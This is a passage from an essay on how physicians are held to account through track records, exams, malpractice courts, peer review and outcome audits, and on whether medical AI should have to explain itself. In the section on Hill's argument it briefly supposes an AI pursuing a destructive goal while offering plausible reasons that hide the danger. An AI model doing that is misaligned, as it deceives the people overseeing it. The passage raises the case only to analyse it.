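The dermatologists who foresaw only 11 to 60 percent of their colleagues' errors had no such outcome to guide them. They may have done so badly partly because many errors occurred in typical cases. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* reports that trainees, family doctors and dermatologists all made about 40 percent of their errors on typical examples of a disease. A department that asked for a second opinion only on unusual rashes would miss those errors.

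This evidence is indirect, because predicting where colleagues will go wrong is different from judging whether a proposed diagnosis matches a rash. A reviewer might do better at that. The range also doesn't measure how often the dermatologists predicted errors that didn't occur, and someone who predicted errors everywhere would foresee every error that did.

Agreement with the group doesn't reliably identify the best judges either. Goldberg looked for a way to pick out the most accurate psychologists without knowing the true diagnoses. Consistent psychologists were no more accurate than inconsistent ones. Equations based on psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group's average, while those based on psychologists who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. A hospital that relied on the psychologists who agreed with the majority would have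 avoided the worst judges but also missed some of the best.

### How long must a track record be?

The surest way to find out whether someone's unexplained judgments are good is to count how many turn out to be right. This takes longer than one might expect. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The clinic wants its radiologists to catch 85 percent of cancers, a rate called sensitivity. This radiologist catches only 75 percent, but the clinic doesn't know that yet.

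The radiologist encounters about 30 cancers in a year and might catch 23 of them, or 77 percent. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 percent, so it is hard to tell from one year's results whether the radiologist is performing poorly or was unlucky.

To do better, the clinic has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, it might accept a 5 percent chance of concluding that a radiologist differs from the standard when they do not (a two-sided 5 percent test), and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80 percent power). The number of cancers it needs is approximately

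n = [1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Each square root measures how much the results would vary by chance, first for a radiologist who meets the standard and then for this one. The answer is about 113 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that takes about 19,000 mammograms, or nearly four years of work.

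Comparing two radiologists is slower still, because chance affects both results. If they read different women's films, each needs about 250 cancers, which takes more than eight years. By then, either may have improved, got worse or retired.

The false alarm rate is much quicker to measure, since almost 5,000 of the women screened each year do not have cancer. If the radiologist wrongly calls back 10 percent of them, one year is enough to estimate that rate to within about a percentage point. The clinic needs to know both the false alarm rate and the share of cancers caught, because anyone can catch more cancers by calling back more women.

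Four years is also optimistic, because a missed cancer counts only once someone finds it. And breast cancer is common compared with the infections in the Flemish study. A doctor there would have to see more than 50,000 apparently mild cases to encounter 113 that were actually serious, and no doctor will ever have a track record that long. Hospitals can pool results from many physicians, but a pooled figure describes the group and may hide one bad doctor. An AI system can build a record faster, because one that did the reading of 40 such radiologists would encounter 113 cancers in about five weeks, though the clinics would still have to wait for the missed ones to be found.

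## What holds physicians to account, if not explanation?

Medicine holds physicians to account through several partial checks. Examiners and supervisors decide who may practice, colleagues review one another's work, hospitals track results, and injured patients can sue. Tracking results is too slow to be the only check, because a clinic may need four years to find out that a radiologist misses too many cancers, and it cannot keep the radiologist from practicing in the meantime. A physician can pass all of these checks without knowing what caused a particular judgment.

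### Training and examinations

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe that newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while more experienced doctors do not. They reason that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients, and that this trade-off becomes less worthwhile as the doctor's errors become rarer.

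The arrangement assumes that supervisors can tell when a trainee is ready to work alone. US training programs record supervisors' opinions as "milestone" ratings. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with patient outcomes in 455,120 hospital stays under the care of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialize in hospital care. Patients whose doctors had high overall ratings were no less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors had low ones.

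Scores on board certification exams predicted deaths better. US doctors can earn this certification in their specialty on top of a license to practice. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had a seven-day mortality rate 8.0 percent lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 13.0 percent. Overall, 3.5 percent of patients died within a week, so the difference was roughly 3 fewer deaths in every 1,000 stays. The analysis adjusted for differences between hospitals, so the result doesn't just reflect high scorers getting jobs at better ones.

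Here the exam predicted deaths but the ratings from people who had watched the doctors did not, which is a problem for the defense of supervised practice that Gelwick draws from Polanyi. But supervisors may already have held back the trainees who worried them most, so the ratings may have compared only doctors who were good enough to finish. Ratings have also done better in other studies. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that they predicted surgeons' early results. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that ratings of professionalism and communication matched what patients later said about the doctor, though the link with patients' health is less clear.

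Results for the US licensing exam resemble those for board certification. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart failure, pneumonia or one of three other common conditions. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6 percent lower odds of a patient dying in the hospital. Since 2.7 percent of the patients died, that is a difference of between 1 and 2 deaths per 1,000 patients. Some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. Every doctor in the study had passed, so it doesn't show how patients would have fared with people who failed.

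Differences between physicians accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals for about 12 percent. Even a perfect test of physicians would therefore not measure most of what determines whether a patient survives. Abulela and colleagues also found no significant difference between certified and uncertified doctors after adjusting for exam scores and other factors. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews older studies of heart attacks, which had conflicting results. In one study of 101,251 patients, certified doctors met more of the standards for good care, but their patients were no more likely to survive. In another, certified doctors' patients had lower mortality.

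Some doctors also have to keep showing what they know. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sends participating doctors up to 30 questions every three months, lets them look things up, and decides after five years whether they have passed. ABIM (2025) reports that doctors in the top quarter of scores had 8 percent lower seven-day mortality than those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The scores can therefore help identify doctors whose patients do better. But those stays took place in the two years before the doctors started answering the questions, so the study doesn't show that answering them improves practice.

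Exams test what a physician knows, on the assumption that the physician will use it in practice. The inexperienced family doctors could list almost as many relevant background facts as their seniors but hardly used them to diagnose, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Still, the modest links between exam results and mortality suggest that it is true often enough for the exams to be useful.

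### Judging a decision in court

A licensed doctor makes thousands of decisions that no examiner will see. When one ends badly, the patient can sue for negligence, and a court then has to judge that decision. The English test for negligence comes from the 1957 case of John Bolam, who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that uses an electric current to set off a seizure. Nobody had held him down. A distinguished psychiatrist told the court that this was "foolhardy", but other experts agreed with Bolam's doctor, as the doctors' defense organization MDDUS recounts in *A responsible body of medical men*.

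The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" (quoted in MDDUS, *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*). The jury found for the hospital. It did not need to know what the doctor had been thinking, because the experts could supply reasons for the practice. Under the Bolam test, a good justification is enough even if it played no part in the doctor's decision.

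Forty years later, the House of Lords limited the experts' authority in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in a London hospital with croup, suffered severe brain damage when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The hospital admitted that a senior doctor had been negligent in failing to come and see him. But she said that she would not have intubated him if she had come, so the House of Lords had to consider whether not intubating him would have been acceptable. Since nobody had made that decision at the bedside, there was no causal explanation to find, only reasons for and against it.

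The Lords ruled that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion if it is "incapable of withstanding logical analysis", though they expected this to be rare. The opinion of the experts who would not have intubated withstood that analysis, and the family lost.

A recent Scottish case shows how the two rules work together. Neil McCulloch, 39, was in the hospital with fluid around his heart after an attack of chest pain. A cardiologist looked at an ultrasound of his heart, found nothing alarming, and went to see whether he looked as well as the scan suggested. He had just showered and was moving around. He chatted with her and said he had no pain. She saw no reason to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. Four days later, the day after he went home, his heart stopped and he died.

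In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not prescribed a drug to shrink the pool of fluid around a patient's heart. Like the doctors who left the breathing tube out of the man with COVID-19, she withheld a treatment, but her patient died. One expert said he would usually have prescribed the drug. Another saw no benefit in it for a patient without pain. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the cardiologist had not been negligent, because a responsible body of doctors supported her view.

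McCulloch's death did not count as proof that his doctor was negligent. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, an earlier case about an operation that turned out to be unnecessary, Lord Scarman said that later events do not make a decision negligent if responsible doctors would have accepted it at the time. This is fair to physicians, who have to decide before they know how things will turn out. But it also means that a court checks whether a decision was within the range that responsible doctors accept, which is an easier standard to meet than being right.

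The cardiologist's note of her visit left out part of what she and McCulloch had discussed, and she gave evidence about the visit nearly eight years later. People report their reasons poorly even minutes after a choice, so nobody could be sure that she remembered hers correctly. But the case did not depend on her memory of them, because the experts could judge whether withholding the drug was reasonable for a patient in his condition, whatever her reasons were.

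The legal standard is only as good as the profession's own. If respected doctors share a mistaken practice, each can defend it by pointing to the others, and a judge without medical training will rarely be able to show that the practice is illogical.

### Few injured patients sue

A court can judge a decision only if somebody brings a claim. The best-known figures on how often this happens come from a review of about 30,000 hospital records from 1984 in New York State. According to *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients*, medical care injured patients in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and negligence caused 27.6 percent of those injuries, or about one negligent injury in every 100 stays.

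In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (1991), Localio, Lawthers and Brennan matched the records with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight filed a claim. After adjusting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers put the rate at about 1.5 percent. Most of the claims in the sample were about events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. Localio and colleagues concluded that litigation rarely holds anyone accountable for substandard care.

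Once patients do file claims, the system sorts them better. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers and judge whether a medical error had caused the injury. They reached a verdict on 1,441:

| Reviewers' verdict | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 653 | 236 |
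| Injury, but no error | 145 | 370 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 |

The outcome matched the reviewers' verdict in 73 percent of the claims. The reviewers found errors in 81 percent of the claims that led to payment and 37 percent of those that did not, so winning a malpractice claim does not show that a physician's care was good.

These figures may make the system look a little better than it was, because the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, although Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore it. The process was also slow and expensive. Claims closed an average of five years after the injury, and for every dollar paid to patients, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other overhead.

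Together, the two studies suggest that only about 1 in 90 patients with a negligent injury receives compensation. The estimate is rough, because the studies cover different places and years, and error is not quite the same as negligence. It still suggests that courts do little to find bad care.

Malpractice claims may still influence physicians through fear. Litigation and Trial's *NEJM study on malpractice risk by physician specialty* (2011), a post on a law blog, quotes research in which 5 to 22 percent of US physicians faced a claim each year, depending on specialty, and 1 to 5 percent faced one that led to a payment. Almost every physician in a high-risk specialty can expect at least one claim during a career. But when most claims lead to no payment and most negligence leads to no claim, a physician learns little from being sued about what to do differently.

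### When colleagues check the work

Colleagues can catch a mistake before it harms anyone. In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose each catches 75 percent of cancers. If they missed cancers independently, together they would catch about 94 percent, because both would miss only one cancer in sixteen. If they always missed the same cancers, the second reader would add nothing. The true gain is somewhere in between, because some tumors are hard for anyone to see.

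A second reader also adds false alarms. If two radiologists each wrongly flag 10 percent of healthy women, independently of each other, a clinic that acts on every suspicion would call back 19 percent of them. Programs commonly have a third reader settle disagreements, or have the first two discuss them. None of the readers has to explain how they came to see a shadow as suspicious. The method requires readers of similar skill who make different mistakes, and the second should not rely on the first's opinion.

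Physicians make most decisions without a second physician checking them. Hospital departments instead hold conferences to discuss patients who died or suffered complications, where colleagues can ask what the physician knew at the time and what else might have been done. Because they all know the outcome by then, a mistake can look more obvious than it was.

They may also disagree about whether there was a mistake. Studdert and colleagues had a second physician review 148 of the claim files without knowing the first one's verdict. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

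κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.80 for surgery, 0.76 for medication, 0.56 for obstetrics and 0.42 for diagnosis. If both reviewers found an error in 63 percent of files, the overall rate, they would agree on 53 percent of files by chance. A kappa of 0.80 would then mean agreement on about 91 percent of files, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean agreement on about 73 percent.

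Two physicians who each had the whole file and more than an hour and a half to study it would disagree about roughly one diagnosis in four. The figure for diagnosis is imprecise because it rests on only some of the 148 pairs. It rose to 0.63 when the researchers excluded files that the first reviewer had called a close call, which suggests that colleagues can recognize the clearest errors.

If a single colleague reviews a diagnosis, the verdict may depend a good deal on which colleague it is. This is worrying because reviewers readily blame physicians for diagnostic errors. In the New York records, they attributed 75 percent of injuries from diagnostic mishaps to negligence, compared with 17 percent of injuries during surgery (Leape 1991, *Nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients*). The courts' reluctance to choose between two respectable groups of doctors is easier to understand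 if verdicts vary with the reviewer.

### Counting results

Hospitals can avoid some of these disagreements by measuring physicians' recent work against an explicit standard. In audit and feedback, someone might count how many of a physician's patients with diabetes had the recommended tests, then tell the physician the result. The method assumes that physicians want to do well but don't know how they are doing, and that they will change when they find out.

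A 2012 Cochrane review combined 140 randomized trials of such feedback, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarizes the results. The median improvement was 4.3 percentage points, so if 60 of every 100 patients had been getting the recommended care, about 64 would get it after the feedback. A quarter of the programs improved care by 16 points or more, while another quarter had no effect or made things worse. Feedback worked better when performance was poor to begin with, and when a supervisor or colleague gave it more than once, with a clear target and a plan. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* notes that three successive versions of the review concluded that the gains are small but potentially important.

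An audit of this kind can show whether a patient had a blood test, but not whether a family doctor was right to feel uneasy about a child. It requires someone to write down the right course of action in advance, which is impossible for much of what experienced physicians do.

Counting outcomes gets around that problem, because whether a surgeon's patients survive doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the technique. Heart surgery suits this method because the operations are common and most of the deaths it causes happen soon afterwards. In *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021) examined the scores that the US government uses to adjust payments to clinicians. Among 38,830 clinicians, the scores had no relation to how often a hospital's surgical patients suffered complications. But hospitals whose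 heart surgeons had low scores had more deaths after coronary bypass operations.

New York State began publishing death rates after bypass surgery in the early 1990s. In Britain, the push to publish came from a scandal at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies and young children had died after heart operations. An anesthetist there had collected figures and raised the alarm, but the operations continued for years. A public inquiry reported in 2001, and British heart surgeons later began publishing their results. Colleagues at Bristol had been close enough to see the problem, but the hospital had no agreed way to act on what they saw.

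Publishing death rates gives surgeons a reason to avoid patients at high risk of dying. A surgeon might operate each year on 100 patients with a 2 percent risk of death and 10 very sick ones with a 20 percent risk. On average, two patients from each group would die, for an overall death rate of 3.6 percent. By turning the very sick patients away, the surgeon could cut the rate to 2 percent without operating any better.

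Registries try to prevent this by comparing a surgeon's deaths with the number expected from each patient's age and illnesses. But suppose the registry's form leaves out some of what makes the 10 patients so sick, so their risk of death is estimated at only 10 percent. The expected number of deaths will then be three instead of four, and the surgeon will seem to have a third more deaths than an average surgeon would. Turning the 10 away makes the record look average again, even if the operation would have given them a better chance of survival.

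Soon after New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, critics charged that surgeons were turning away high-risk patients to protect their records. Deaths after bypass surgery fell in the state, but they also fell elsewhere, and researchers still disagree about how much publication helped and how many patients surgeons turned away. An experienced surgeon may sense that a patient is frail in ways that no form records. This tacit knowledge helps the surgeon choose whom to operate on, but it could also help the surgeon avoid patients whose deaths would hurt the surgeon's record.

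### What explanations are still for

These checks can work without a true account of what caused a judgment. Physicians still have to explain a great deal, because patients, colleagues and students need explanations for purposes other than checking the physician's accuracy.

Patients need explanations to choose their care. Nadine Montgomery, who gave birth to a son in Scotland in 1999, had diabetes, which meant a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck (Gollop, Morrison and colleagues, *Montgomery*, 2015). Her obstetrician did not warn her of this risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he ran short of oxygen and has cerebral palsy. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case (2015), the obstetrician thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that women who knew about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed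 was not in the mother's interest.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the doctor could explain her judgment, but she had made a choice that belonged to the patient. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and that the Bolam test does not determine what they must disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this patient would. For instance, a small risk of losing the sight of one eye matters more to someone who is already blind in the other. Doctors also cannot wait for patients to ask about risks, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask.

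This duty covers only part of the doctor's thinking. In the McCulloch case, the UK Supreme Court imagined a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and judges that only four are reasonable for the patient. The doctor must describe all four, with their risks and benefits, but need not mention the other six if a responsible body of doctors would also have ruled them out. The duty to explain begins after much of the expert judgment is over. Doctors can usually list risks and alternatives, even if they can't say exactly how they arrived at the shortlist.

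A colleague who takes over a patient needs to know what has happened so far, what the first doctor suspects and what should prompt a change of plan. A handover can fail because one plain fact is lost, however well everyone understands their own reasoning. When the cardiologist went to see McCulloch, nobody had told her that he had already gone home once and come back. Three days later, someone telephoned to ask whether she agreed with discharging him again. She was about to operate in another city and said that the consultant in charge should decide.

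Students need explanations that direct their attention to the right features. A teacher's explanation can be a rationalization and still be a good lesson, provided the features the teacher points out do indicate the disease.

Harmed patients and their families want an explanation of their own case. A widow wants to know what happened to her husband, whether anyone was at fault and what will change. The surgeon's track record may prove that deaths are rare in that surgeon's hands, but it doesn't answer her questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the same point about statistical evidence in general, which can be used to justify a way of making decisions but not to assign blame for any one of them. They think society demands an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, there is some reason to suspect a mistake, and people could do something about the mistake if they knew of it.

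A physician who is answerable in this sense has to face the people affected, give reasons they can challenge, and accept the consequences if the reasons don't hold up. This is different from being accurate, since a poor physician may do all of it honestly and a brilliant one may refuse. A sincere answer also doesn't have to identify what actually caused the decision. If the family doctors who blamed a man's chest pain on a pulled muscle had told him why they discounted the pain he felt in the garden, he could have corrected them, whether or not that reason had produced their decision.

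People don't demand an explanation from every decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a US judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can contest it, while nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Unlike jurors, who hear one case, physicians go on treating patients, so the explanations they give can also affect what they do next.

### What the checks take for granted

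The checks on physicians observe different things and fail in different ways, but they depend on many of the same conditions:

- Other people can judge the work. Examiners know the right answers, expert witnesses know what good practice looks like, and a second radiologist is about as skilled as the first.
- Where nobody can judge the work itself, somebody can see how it turned out, as when a patient survives an operation or a biopsy finds cancer.
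- A physician changes slowly, so an exam or a record from the last few years is a reasonable guide to next year.
- Physicians have something to lose. A medical board can take away a license, a court can order damages, and colleagues can stop referring patients.
- Physicians usually want their patients to recover.

The last condition probably matters most in daily practice, because the other checks reach so few decisions. Colleagues don't review most prescriptions, and almost none of the New York patients injured by negligence filed a claim. A doctor who calls in the evening to check on a feverish child seldom does so for fear of an audit. But a doctor who wants a patient to recover may still be unable to make that happen. The surgeons at Bristol presumably wanted the children to live, and their failures became clear only when someone counted the deaths.

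## Should AI have to explain itself when physicians cannot?

Physicians keep their licenses without being able to say what caused each of their judgments, but many people think an AI system should have to explain its answers before anyone relies on it in medicine. Philosophers who object call this a double standard. The dispute is mainly about neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical settings, sometimes millions of them. People often call them black boxes because their inputs and outputs are visible, but even their designers cannot follow all the steps in between.

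### The argument for equal treatment

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI expect medicine to resemble engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces on it well. Physicians often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

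Explanations have also misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate.

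London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, testing whether something works matters more than explaining why it should. Choosing a less accurate AI system because it is easier to understand means some patients will be misdiagnosed unnecessarily. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this phrase and disputes it.

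The comparison with drugs is limited because a psychiatrist can usually say why a particular patient is taking lithium, even if nobody knows how it works. With a black box, the reason for the advice about a particular patient is missing. London's comparison with clinical judgment is better. Physicians constantly adjust trial results to fit patients who are older or sicker than the participants, and they may be unable to explain the basis for those adjustments.

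In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that we should accept the same kind of explanation from AI that we accept from people. We don't ask judges or officials to describe what happened in their brains. We accept ordinary reasons, such as which facts counted most. An insurer's program might show a driver that long experience lowered the predicted risk of an accident and that frequent night trips raised it. A complete technical description of the program would not help the driver.

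According to the British Psychological Society's research digest, the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we ask more of AI than of people because we mistakenly believe that we understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the argument of Zerilli and colleagues into numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
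2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to show either that AI is more opaque than people or that AI's opacity can be a reason to worry even if people are equally opaque.

### Is a physician as opaque as a neural network?

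The experiments on physicians show that their stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced their judgments, which supports half of the claim that physicians and AI are equally opaque. In some ways a neural network is easier to study. A common tool called LIME makes many small changes to a case, records how the system's answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. This is policy capturing applied to a machine. Each Plymouth doctor rated 130 patients and might have rated some of them differently on another day, whereas a typical image-reading network can process thousands of altered images and will always give the same answer for the same image. As with the doctors, though, a weighted sum can predict the system's answers well without describing how the system works.

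The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that the outputs of some networks cannot be explained by reasons of the ordinary kind. A network might sort images by a quantity calculated by multiplying the color values of some pixels and dividing by those of others. When a radiologist says that the lungs look over-inflated, a colleague knows what to look for, but no everyday word corresponds to the network's quantity. An explanation program can suggest an approximate translation, such as "the edge of the shadow", but nobody can check it without knowing what the network's quantity means.

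This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to give human reasons, but physicians partly share it. The breast specialists who saw a mammogram for half a second were responding to something they could not locate, though they could at least look again and find a lump or a distortion to show a colleague.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often misreport why they made a decision, but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she ignores experience in the next case, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she starts to judge applicants by their experience, so her reason becomes a true account of her later decisions even if it was false when she gave it.

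The explanation programs that Peters discusses are separate from the systems they explain and don't influence them. For example, a system might use people's ethnicity to predict whether they will commit another crime after leaving prison. If ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, the explanation program could wrongly report that the system used age. That report would stay wrong until a programmer corrected it, whereas a person who gave the same false reason might start judging people by age.

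Some experiments support Peters. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness studies, people who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. In another study, people defended the opposite of a political opinion they had just expressed, and their views often remained changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons. But the effect is not dependable, since Sagana and colleagues found that people seldom adopted altered ratings as their own.

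The evidence about physicians is less favorable to Peters. People can be held to a stated reason only if somebody notices when they depart from it. Complaints about inconsistency are rare, and Peters infers from this that people mostly live up to their reasons. But the two rheumatologists in the same department could not have learned from each other's accounts how differently they judged severity. The Plymouth doctors had presumably been citing family history as a risk factor for years, yet it had little effect on their decisions. Giving reasons probably regulates physicians best when the reason is a simple rule that a colleague could see them break.

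Peters also argues that a physician's intuitions can have a sound origin. A doctor may have learned a rule for good reasons as a student, applied it until it became automatic, and then forgotten the reasons, whereas a network's outputs come from correlations in its data. This is a fair point about origins, but surgeons also had reasons for learning radical mastectomy, and Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

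Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI. In 2022 Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. The contrast also fits newer systems such as language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, less well, because the same model writes both the reasons and the answer, and reasons written first can influence the answer. Those reasons still may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

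### Equally opaque but not equally safe

Hill is willing to grant that AI can be as transparent as people, but denies that this means nobody should worry. Human minds are opaque, but they evolved slowly and are much alike, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill borrows an example from theorists who fear that AI could destroy humanity. An AI system told to make paper clips might turn the universe into them, which no human manager would do, whatever the manager was thinking. If the system could also give plausible reasons for its actions, those reasons would help hide the danger.

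Hill applies the same argument to discrimination. People know roughly what human racism looks like, but an AI system might treat people unfairly in new ways that nobody has learned to look for. A diagnostic network might also make mistakes that a radiologist would not, beyond familiar ones like missing a tumor. In a hypothetical case, it might learn to diagnose cancer from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, because that hospital treats many cancer patients.

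Human judgment is less uniform than Hill suggests, since expert dermatologists were poor at predicting one another's errors. But those dermatologists shared much common sense about what could count as evidence of a disease. Hill has more difficulty explaining why the remedy should be transparency, because a company worried about scanner marks can test its network on images from other hospitals. Explanations would add the most to such testing when a system relies on something nobody thought to test for.

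Another reason to ask more of AI, according to Günther and Kasirzadeh, is that people design it and can change the design. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and the control software pushed the nose down. The fact that mattered most for preventing another crash was that the software relied on a single sensor. An explanation in human terms, such as that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, leaves that out. Although nobody can inspect and rewire a careless pilot's brain, a manufacturer chooses how its software works and is responsible for that choice.

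This is a strong argument for giving engineers and accident investigators access to a system's design. It is a much weaker argument for requiring the system to explain every answer to its user. A diagram of the control software would not have made a 737 Max passenger any safer, and most patients would gain as little from a diagram of a neural network.

In response to some of these objections, Zerilli and colleagues say they think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They also don't see it as a problem that nobody can punish an algorithm, since punishment is meant to correct bad motives and an algorithm has none. That is true of the algorithm, but the company selling it can be tempted to hide its failures.

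They concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little point in adopting a system that was no better than a person. But this is mainly a reason to demand more accuracy and fairness from AI. It doesn't follow that a system that diagnoses better than a physician must also explain itself better.

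Hendrik Kempt and colleagues suggest judging AI's explanations against those physicians actually offer, rather than against an ideal of medical reasoning. On that view, a system that recommends treatments might need to provide a fairly full explanation, since physicians usually discuss the options with the patient. A system that reads X-rays might need to provide little more than the short list of findings a radiologist would write.

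### Is a good test result enough?

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions on when a physician may rely on a black-box system. The Validation View requires only that the system has passed the kind of testing that drugs and medical devices must pass. The Explanation View also requires the physician to have an explanation of why the system gave its answer.

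In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

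London replies that the network was not biased. It had correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose without testing it for that. This is right, and it means that a model is validated only for a particular use. But a trial of sending patients home might have revealed the problem only after some patients with asthma had become dangerously ill, whereas someone who could read the model could find the problem without putting anyone at risk.

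Holm argues that testing is not enough when physician and patient have to decide together. In an example Holm takes from other philosophers, a black box ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her physician can tell her about the side effects and how accurate the system is, but not why the system predicts this operation will work better than a less drastic one. Holm doubts that she can make an informed choice on that basis. The best treatment for her also depends on what she values, which no prediction can determine. Holm accepts that testing may be enough for some other medical decisions.

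Suppose the system predicts that the cancer will return in 8 percent of patients like this woman after the removal of both breasts, and in 10 percent after a smaller operation. She might well decide that a difference of 2 percentage points does not justify the larger operation. From these predictions, she can learn what is likely to happen to her, and researchers can test their accuracy without knowing how the system makes them. The predictions are also close to what the *Montgomery* ruling obliges doctors to disclose.

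She may want more than that. If the ranking depends on an inherited gene, a laboratory can confirm the result and her sister may want a test. She needs a justification that her physician can check, which would be useful even if the system had reached its ranking in some other way. Holm's example therefore makes a better case for justifications than for causal explanations. But when the system has found a pattern that no physician recognizes, her physician may have no justification to offer except the system's track record.

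Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard raise a more practical objection to relying on accuracy. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Physicians may ignore a system they don't understand, so a less accurate system that they will use could do more good. This is a good reason not to judge a system only by its accuracy in the laboratory. But London also asks for trials that compare AI with usual care and measure what happens to patients. If physicians in such a trial ignored the system, the results would reflect that.

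Hospitals may also have to choose between accuracy and understanding less often than London assumes. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that models people can understand often perform as well as black boxes, particularly on data such as ages and test results.

### Explanations built after the answer

When no readable model is good enough, developers often add a second program that produces a post-hoc explanation, which it works out afterwards from the black box's inputs and outputs. For example, it might draw a heat map, coloring the parts of an X-ray that most affected the answer.

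Boris Babic and colleagues warned against these explanations in the journal *Science* in 2021. They wrote that such explanations are "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction and that their apparent advantage is "fool's gold", as quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a statistics blog. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and the law professor Glenn Cohen later argued against making explainability a legal duty, because current explanations often don't, and possibly cannot, meet the conditions that would justify one.

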